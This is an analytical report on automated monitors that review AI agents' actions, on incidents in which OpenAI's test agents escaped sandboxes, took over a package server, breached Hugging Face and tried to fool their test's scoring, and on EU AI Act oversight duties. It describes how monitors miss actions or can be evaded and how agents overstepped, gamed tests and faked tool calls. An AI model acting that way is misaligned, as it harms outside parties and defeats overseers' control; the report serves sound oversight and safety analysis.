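The company with 50 agents would need nine people to review all of its 1,000 calls an hour. An automated monitor, a program that can flag, block or pause an agent's actions, could check every call so that people review only the few that look dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such monitors, built from language models. Some check an action before it runs, some follow a session while the agent works, and some read the record afterwards. Earlier checks can prevent more harm but have less evidence to go on.

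### Checking each action before it runs

Claude Code's auto mode checks single actions. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules settle the simple cases. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. It also applies any rules the user has written for particular commands.
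2. All other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter blocks the call, the model examines it again and reasons in writing before deciding.
4. If the second check also blocks the call, the harness tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way, without working around the block.
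5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the decision returns to the user.

Auto mode suspends very broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the filter. It also checks what a command would do, not just its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model evaluates the script's contents, so it should detect 40 deletions inside one shell command.

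The classifier, the model that makes both checks, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Omitting these prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overreached. A version without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

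In the storage job, this design would give the classifier the engineer's request and a call to delete volume 31, but not the list of volumes or when a machine last mounted them. The classifier couldn't distinguish volume 31 from the other 39. Anthropic's default rules cover mass deletion of cloud storage, so it might well block every deletion. After three blocks, the engineer would have to decide, and could easily reply "yes, delete all 40".

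According to Anthropic's later documentation, a company's own code can now attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier treats that note as trusted context. The storage company could attach each volume's mount history to the list. The classifier would then have the fact it needs, but only if someone at the company had realised that mount history matters.

OpenAI released an equivalent for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most Codex actions run inside the sandbox without review. When the agent asks to do something outside it, a second agent approves or denies the request. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720, which would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, went to the reviewer, which denied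 seven. After four of those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, says that this reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. It would therefore be more likely than Anthropic's classifier to notice that something mounts volume 31 every night. The extra material also gives an agent or an attacker more ways to influence the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands, but don't say how often.

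### One real alert in six

In March Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions. The overreaching actions came from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In a typical case, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
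| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most alerts can be false when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 calls in 10,000 are dangerous. The classifier blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, which is about 40 false alarms. With a false-negative rate of 17%, it catches about eight of the 10 dangerous calls. Only about eight of the 48 alerts, or one in six, are real.

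| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | False alarms | Caught | Missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 17 | 68% |

OpenAI's snapshot suggests that ten dangerous actions in 10,000 is a reasonable guess for coding work. The reviewer denied seven actions, and OpenAI found that it caught 90.3% of overreaching actions invented for testing. If all seven denials were correct, the actions it reviewed would have included about eight dangerous ones. If some were false alarms, there were probably fewer.

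The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic added the slower check. The fast filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms and catch about nine dangerous calls, so only one alert in 92 would be real. The second check removes about 810 of the false alarms but misses about one more dangerous call.

In auto mode, a false alarm usually does little harm because the agent receives the refusal and tries something else. If the 48 alerts went to a person instead, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 24 minutes, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000 calls. But a reviewer who has dismissed 40 false alarms may start dismissing real ones. If that person approved dangerous commands as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, seven of the eight caught actions would still run. People may do better when a warning shows them where to look. Even so, it would be safer to keep a flagged action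 blocked until somebody has checked a specific fact about it, such as which job uses the volume.

The 17% miss rate is less certain than the 0.4% because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. If unnoticed overreach is also harder for a classifier to detect, the true miss rate is higher.

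### Later tests and the move to a default

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert invented attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over all the attacks, including those Anthropic had worked from, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

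The result on the unseen attacks is good evidence of improvement, but it does not show that the miss rate has fallen from 17% to 7% since March, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, whereas the 52 actions came from agents that were trying to help. An agent that steals a password is easier to recognise as dangerous than one that deletes the wrong test volume on request.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which the agent read material containing hidden instructions. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative about monitoring. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of runs with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction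 of about 70%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change its result.

The figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. In the flagged sessions, auto mode did better than manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the auto mode and manual approval sessions may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work. False alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

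Individual cases show more clearly how much harm a monitor can prevent. At Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

Auto mode spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as an opt-in research preview for Team plan customers. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22 Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. In more recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting or an administrator overrides this. Sessions still start with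 manual approval for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

### Following a session while it runs

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI's long-running model got around limits that applied to each action separately, so OpenAI paused internal access and rebuilt the safeguards.

The new monitor reviews the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a constraint set by the user. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the record and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users a better view of long sessions. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, so it trained the model to remember them.

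OpenAI doesn't give false-alarm or miss rates for this monitor, and its replay of past failures is encouraging but too small and selective to estimate them. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less. OpenAI says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, but when Anthropic made the same change to its classifier by adding a second check, the share of overreaching actions it missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Without both rates, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's monitor also misses more than it used to.

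This arrangement also lets the person who wants the task finished decide whether to continue. OpenAI later set a different rule for training runs and evaluations in which models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

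Stopping when in doubt is the better default for a serious alert, since a wrongly paused run can usually resume, but it is still slow. An agent that acts every two seconds completes 900 actions in the 30 minutes after the alert. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, so the total since the concern was flagged could reach 1,800. For actions that do damage immediately, the monitor would have to pause the session itself and let people decide afterwards.

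Neither arrangement would help much with the storage clean-up. A monitor that followed the whole session would have the list of volumes and could detect that the agent never checked when they were last used. But the agent isn't bypassing any constraint, so a monitor looking for evasion would have nothing to flag.

### Reading the record afterwards

OpenAI began monitoring its internal coding agents before the long-running model caused problems. In March 2026 it said a monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, and it received everything the agent had read and done, including the agent's chain of thought. More severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

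The monitor found agents that had disguised commands, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed most of the misbehaviour to agents being too eager to finish the task. It said it had not detected sabotage or scheming (the covert pursuit of an agent's own goals).

The monitor read 99.9% of traffic, but that figure does not measure how much misbehaviour it recognised. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees raised on their own, as well as others. This is a fairly easy test, because it includes only misbehaviour obvious enough for a busy employee to notice. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from bespoke and local set-ups. These may also lack other safeguards, so their share of the risk could be larger than their tiny share of the traffic.

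A monitor that reads finished sessions can't block anything, but it can still limit harm that takes time to develop. The storage agent finishes just after 15:00, and the billing job doesn't need volume 31 until 02:00. If the monitor were instructed to look for deletions made without checking recent use, an alert at 15:30 would leave more than ten hours to restore the volume from a snapshot. If the agent had published customer records instead, an alert 30 minutes later would come far too late.

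A monitor's flags can also help measure how well a model behaves, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but its chain of thought also reveals less about misbehaviour, so a monitor that relies on this text would raise fewer flags even if the behaviour were the same. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could plant a known set of harmful actions in both models' records and compare how many the monitor finds.

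### Can a model check its own kind?

If the agent and the monitor are similar models, they may make the same mistakes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of faulty code changes and used models from the same family to classify their comments. The paper acknowledges a related problem, that language models evaluating text can favour output like their own.

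Suppose two monitors each miss 17% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, only about 3% of dangerous actions get past both. If they always fail on the same cases, 17% get past both, and the second monitor adds only false alarms. A company can estimate how much the monitors' misses overlap by giving both the same planted errors and counting those that neither catches.

In a more serious version of the objection, critics of OpenAI's monitoring argued that a model with hidden aims might not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company's most capable models are still the best monitors on balance, since most of the misbehaviour found so far comes from an obsession with completing the task. The researcher added that several monitors, including older models, check each trajectory. Anthropic responds to the concern by withholding the agent's explanations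 from the classifier, so that it judges only what the agent does.

These are good answers for overeager agents, but they would be less effective against an agent that planned to evade its monitor. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, because a model that hides its intentions can make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where nothing reviews it. Using a different model as the monitor also doesn't help when both models lack the same fact, since an older model from another company has no more information about the billing job than the storage agent does.

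### What counts as permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each version outweighed its benefits.

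Anthropic's later documentation sets a stricter standard. To clear a block, the user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch of code that the agent will overwrite. The approval normally covers that action only once. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user says, so the user must either leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Users can also state limits, such as "don't push". The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation at every check, so a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

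A strict standard would stop the storage agent from treating "delete unused storage" as permission to delete 40 particular volumes. But if an engineer then names all 40, the classifier is correct to treat that as explicit permission, even though the engineer doesn't know what volume 31 is for. Reading the conversation more closely can't solve this, because that information isn't in the conversation.

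### Developers as judges of their own monitors

Nearly all the error rates above come from companies that sell the agent and the monitor together. They chose the test cases, what counted as dangerous and which results to publish. In their defence, Anthropic published the 17% and said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. It also let Apollo keep some attacks secret. OpenAI has published Auto-review's code and default policy, so outsiders can test them.

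This makes it unlikely that the figures are badly misleading about the cases tested, but it doesn't show that they apply to another company's systems. Anthropic's staff produced the 10,000 calls behind the 0.4%, and according to its documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the customer's infrastructure. A hospital or a bank might therefore see many more false alarms.

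A company can test an automated monitor with planted errors, as it would test a human reviewer. About 54 errors are enough to estimate a miss rate near 17% to within ten percentage points, and the company can run them in an afternoon. It should run each case more than once, since a language model may give different verdicts on the same action. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 20 repeats showed only that Claude Opus changed its verdict less than about 16% of the time.

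### Trusting the monitor too much

People who know that a monitor is running may stop watching, or give the agent riskier work. Anthropic's testers let through about eight times as many of the planted commands as the classifier did. So even if people stopped watching altogether, the classifier alone would let through fewer dangerous actions than human reviewers, unless agents in auto mode attempted about eight times as many. That increase seems large, but agents in auto mode also work for longer without a person, and some users now let them run overnight.

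There is little direct evidence on how much people relax when a monitor is present. The analysts who followed their agent's preference in 86% of choices were trusting the agent's arguments, not a safety check. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their automated reviewers guarantee nothing. But auto mode is now the default, so many Claude Code users have it without choosing it. Claude Code shows them a notice explaining the change when they start their first session in auto mode. Some of them probably still believe that the software has checked every action that runs, but edits to project files, for instance, usually skip the classifier.

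### Which decisions remain with people

People still write the rules that a monitor applies. A classifier can recognise a deletion, but somebody at the company has to specify which systems are trusted, which data is sensitive and which actions the monitor must never approve. OpenAI advises customers who get too many review requests to adjust what the sandbox allows instead of configuring the reviewer to approve them all.

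A company can also send some actions straight to a person. In Claude Code, a rule can require the user's approval for a particular command even in auto mode, and some tools always require an answer from the user. The storage company could use such a rule for deletions and show the engineer the table of mount histories, in line with Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes.

Someone also has to resolve the cases that a monitor can't. After repeated denials, Claude Code asks the user again. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it.

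In March, if no person was present to ask, Claude Code ended the session when it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to later documentation, it refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, unless the company has connected another way to get approval. This is reasonable for a false alarm, but it gives more attempts to an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous. The company should report these blocks to a person even if the run continues.

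People must also choose how to balance false alarms against misses. If ten in every 10,000 calls are dangerous, Anthropic's slower check prevents about 780 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it lets through. If a false alarm costs a dollar of lost time, the slower check is worth having in a company's own monitor only when a missed action costs less than about $780 on average. It is probably worth having for edits to a draft web page. For deletions that could stop billing, the company might accept the extra false alarms, or have a person check each deletion against the mount history.

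## How did human oversight perform in real incidents?

Experiments on reviewers and monitors test one decision at a time. In a real incident, different people receive different pieces of evidence over days or weeks, and the damage depends partly on how long they take to put them together. Judging how oversight performed requires knowing when the first harmful action occurred, when the first noticeable signal appeared, when someone first became aware of the problem, when it was contained, and when the people affected were notified.

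Few public accounts are detailed enough to include all five. The best documented case is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside research group have each published a report on it.

### A test that got out of hand

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its customers get, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software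 packages.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that were stuck left messages for each other on the package server, used it to reach the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face in search of help.

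METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could fool it.

### Warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI had its first chance to notice the problem more than six weeks before the attack. On May 26, agents in a training run reached the internet through the package server. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

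On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This looks like the clearest error of judgement in the episode, because the responders had most of the relevant facts. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice. One plausible explanation is that signs of hacking are easy to dismiss when agents have been told to hack, because an alert that would alarm anyone watching an accounting agent could look like the test working as intended.

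The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which failed late on July 4. Responders investigated on July 5 and found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the server offline about nine days after the takeover. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they set up a new board.

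The responders restored the server by erasing the messages, but this did not undo anything the model had learned. OpenAI notes that the agents that built the second board had been in training while the first one existed, so the model could have learned the habit then. By July 5, a team and a group of responders had both seen agents using the board, but the people deciding whether to restart did not know this.

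Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. These two failures need different remedies. More monitoring could help people notice warnings they would otherwise miss, but it wouldn't have helped on June 27, when people saw a warning and let the agents continue.

### A detailed record that nobody read in time

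OpenAI did not notice the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening. A Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data to the agents at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

The agents left plenty of evidence, and METR later studied about 1,300 transcripts with the models' chain of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Some of the reasoning was explicit, as when one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal of finding a solution.

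OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research workloads such as these tests. The tools monitoring the research systems checked for unusual network and account activity. They could detect a network scan but weren't designed to detect an agent writing about its plans.

Even the detailed transcripts gave only a start and end time for each run, so METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. METR also estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. But OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may cover different logs, but the disagreement is a reason to keep a separate record that agents can't alter.

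OpenAI says that the monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in an unfamiliar one. The security team would also have had to stop the agents, which the responders on June 27 chose not to do.

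### How Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to separate security signals from everyday noise, and that a combination of those signals revealed the attack, but it doesn't give the time of detection. METR reports that Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13. They were still copying source code just before 01:00 that day, so the lockout came between about 44 and 67 hours after data was first disclosed.

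By then, the attack had already weakened. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR could not determine why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them, since the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget together. Hugging Face's lockout therefore explains only part of the decline, and the biggest reduction in activity may have been an accident.

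Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. Its first attempt failed because the safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack data. They could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it. A company that plans to use AI to keep up with fast agents should test that the AI will process real attack logs.

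Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing which model was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems prompted a new investigation, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about those credentials on July 20, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* puts the announcement five days after the original disclosure.

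It took a week from the end of the attack to link it to OpenAI's agents because Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. The agents had worked through other companies' services, which obscured where they came from. OpenAI had the transcripts, but apparently nobody searched them for mentions of Hugging Face until the later alert. Such a search would not have been difficult, since OpenAI later found many of the relevant transcripts for METR by searching for keywords that included Hugging Face's web addresses. Hugging Face's public description of thousands of actions by an autonomous agent system was a good reason to run this search on July 16.

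### Five and a half hours on July 19

OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package server at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and this alert led to the discovery. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

Some of the most serious damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in the three hours before responders started to shut down the runs at 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. They took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, an agent completed its assigned challenge.

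If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for critical alerts had applied to this alert, the agents would have stopped by about 12:33, more than two hours before they read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, and on clearer rules about who may pause a test. These changes reduce the time people spend deciding, which was a much larger problem in this incident than the speed of the stop button.

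The response continued after the first runs were stopped. In the early hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the model had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. On July 29, OpenAI shut down one more version it had found afterwards. A company can't be sure it has stopped everything without a complete list of what is running.

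OpenAI also slowed its wider work. Its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, while the company strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring.

The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came at weekends, and so did most of the attack on Hugging Face. This could be coincidence, since the dates all belong to one episode. But agents work just as readily at weekends, when companies usually have fewer staff available. Hugging Face now wants a serious signal to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

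### How long each response took

Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents have much less detailed timelines. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of these agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that leaves open whether executives did.

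The other incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on September 10, 84 days after the event.

The table gives UTC times where available. It lists the attack on Hugging Face twice because the two companies learned of it at different times.

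| Incident | First harmful action | First available signal | First human awareness | Containment | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | June 26, 20:15 | Late May, earlier misuse of the server | June 27, after an alert | July 5, server taken offline | July 6, to the server software's developer |
| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | July 11, 04:38 | Unknown | Unknown, but by July 13 | July 13, agents locked out | July 16, public disclosure |
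| The same attack, as seen by OpenAI | July 11, 04:38 | By July 10, in the agents' unread logs | July 20, link identified | From July 19, 17:37 | July 20 to Hugging Face, July 21 to the public |
| Later attack on OpenAI's research systems | July 13, 08:46 | July 19, 12:03 at the latest | July 19, exact time unknown | From July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI's own systems |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026, date unknown | Unknown | Weeks before the Reuters story, according to employees | Unknown | Public confirmation after the Reuters story |
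| Medicare files | June 18 | Unknown | August, day unknown | Unknown | September 10, to the government |

The dates depend partly on what counts as harm. For example, agents had already used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face on May 26, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Counting from May 26 would add more than six weeks.

OpenAI took much longer to recognise what its agents had done to outsiders than to act once it knew. It took nine days to identify its part in the Hugging Face attack, then told Hugging Face that same day. It took at least 44 days to learn about the Medicare files, then reported to the government between 10 and 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out. The difficulty of detecting agents can't explain the delay in reporting.

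### Were any agents stopped in time?

Hugging Face's response limited the damage but did not prevent it. Its defenders noticed an unfamiliar and very fast attack without help from OpenAI, closed the flaws and locked the agents out, but only after the agents had copied private data.

Better examples come from Anthropic's ordinary internal work, where its classifier flagged an agent's attempt to kill many processes before the commands ran. Employees have also stopped agents there, refusing some of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's test set. Anthropic didn't publish timelines for those refusals, and a prevented action leaves much less to investigate than a successful attack.

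OpenAI's decision to stop a training run on September 20, 2026 may also have come in time, depending on what the agent had already done when somebody noticed.

Human oversight has a less encouraging record in test environments. Claude models got into real systems during misconfigured security exercises at Anthropic, and this went unnoticed from April until the company reviewed its logs in July.

### Agents in tests and agents at work

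The detailed timelines above all concern agents in training or under test, whose tasks and safeguards differed from those of a company's storage agent. OpenAI had told the ExploitGym agents to exploit software, given some of them tasks that may have been impossible, and let many run for days.

OpenAI later repeated the test with the standard instructions and harness that Codex customers use. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the results make sense because the original test had removed these protections.

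A 99% reduction is less reassuring for a large group of agents that share what they learn, because the harm a group does isn't proportional to its size. If the number of attackers also fell by 99%, about seven of the 700 would remain. Seven agents might never have organised themselves in the same way, but on July 10 a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

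The human mistakes probably carry over to ordinary use more easily than the agents' behaviour does. Suppose an employee at the storage company notices in May that the agent sometimes deletes other teams' volumes, but tells only a colleague. In June, an alert fires, and the person on call dismisses it because a clean-up agent is supposed to delete things. In July, the agent deletes volume 31. This could happen with an agent that can't hack, and a small company may have fewer people than OpenAI to notice the pattern. A single person who received every report about agents, and had the authority to suspend an agent while investigating, could have connected the first two events.

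### How far the published accounts can be trusted

The evidence about what the agents did is stronger than the evidence about how OpenAI's staff responded. METR saw a large set of raw transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. Its investigation covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for when its staff saw alerts, made decisions and stopped runs.

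The office of US Rep. Casar objected to these limits in a letter to the company, saying that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not a substitute for public release. METR defends the arrangement as a good precedent but acknowledges its weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. METR's staff sometimes took a while to notice these agents' errors, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it.

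The Decoder reports that METR wants future independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. To assess human oversight, investigators would also need to find out who saw each alert, what they knew at the time, and whether they had the authority to stop the agents. For example, they would need to find out whether the on-call staff on June 27 knew what the other team had seen in May.

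Even perfect accounts of these incidents couldn't show how often oversight fails, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agent sessions took place without trouble. Four of the six cases in the table also come from the same tests at the same company within a month, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

Selective publication also distorts the sample. Hugging Face would have disclosed the attack whoever was behind it, while the wiki incident became public through the press. Other incidents may have stayed private or may not have been discovered yet. The Medicare case went undiscovered for at least six weeks. Successes may also go unreported, because companies have little reason to write a report each time an employee refuses a bad command. If people stopped 99 dangerous actions out of 100 and only the remaining one became public, the published record would show a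 failure rate of 100%. To estimate the real rate, a company would have to count all its agents' sessions and record both the dangerous actions that people stopped and those they missed.

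## What do laws and official guidance require?

The European Union's AI Act sets out what people overseeing an AI system must be able to do, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The first of these oversight duties apply from December 2027. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. If the storage company buys its agent from an AI developer, the developer is the provider and the storage company is the deployer.

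### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of July 27, 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

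As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

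The "safe state" detail is useful because a stop button that left a customer's money in neither of two accounts would arguably fail this requirement. The requirement for awareness of automation bias is much weaker, since even paying people for correct answers barely reduced their deference to a wrong AI. The list barely covers predicting what an action will do and doesn't include replicas.

Article 14 mostly describes what overseers must be able to do, without setting a share of errors they must catch or a time limit for reacting. However, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

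### What the company using it must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An on-call engineer who has to find a manager before pausing an agent may not have the necessary authority.

The company must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. After identifying a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

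Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control those logs. A separate article covers record-keeping by the system itself. A company could therefore meet this retention duty with logs that omit the details of each tool call.

### Which agents fall outside these duties

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts.

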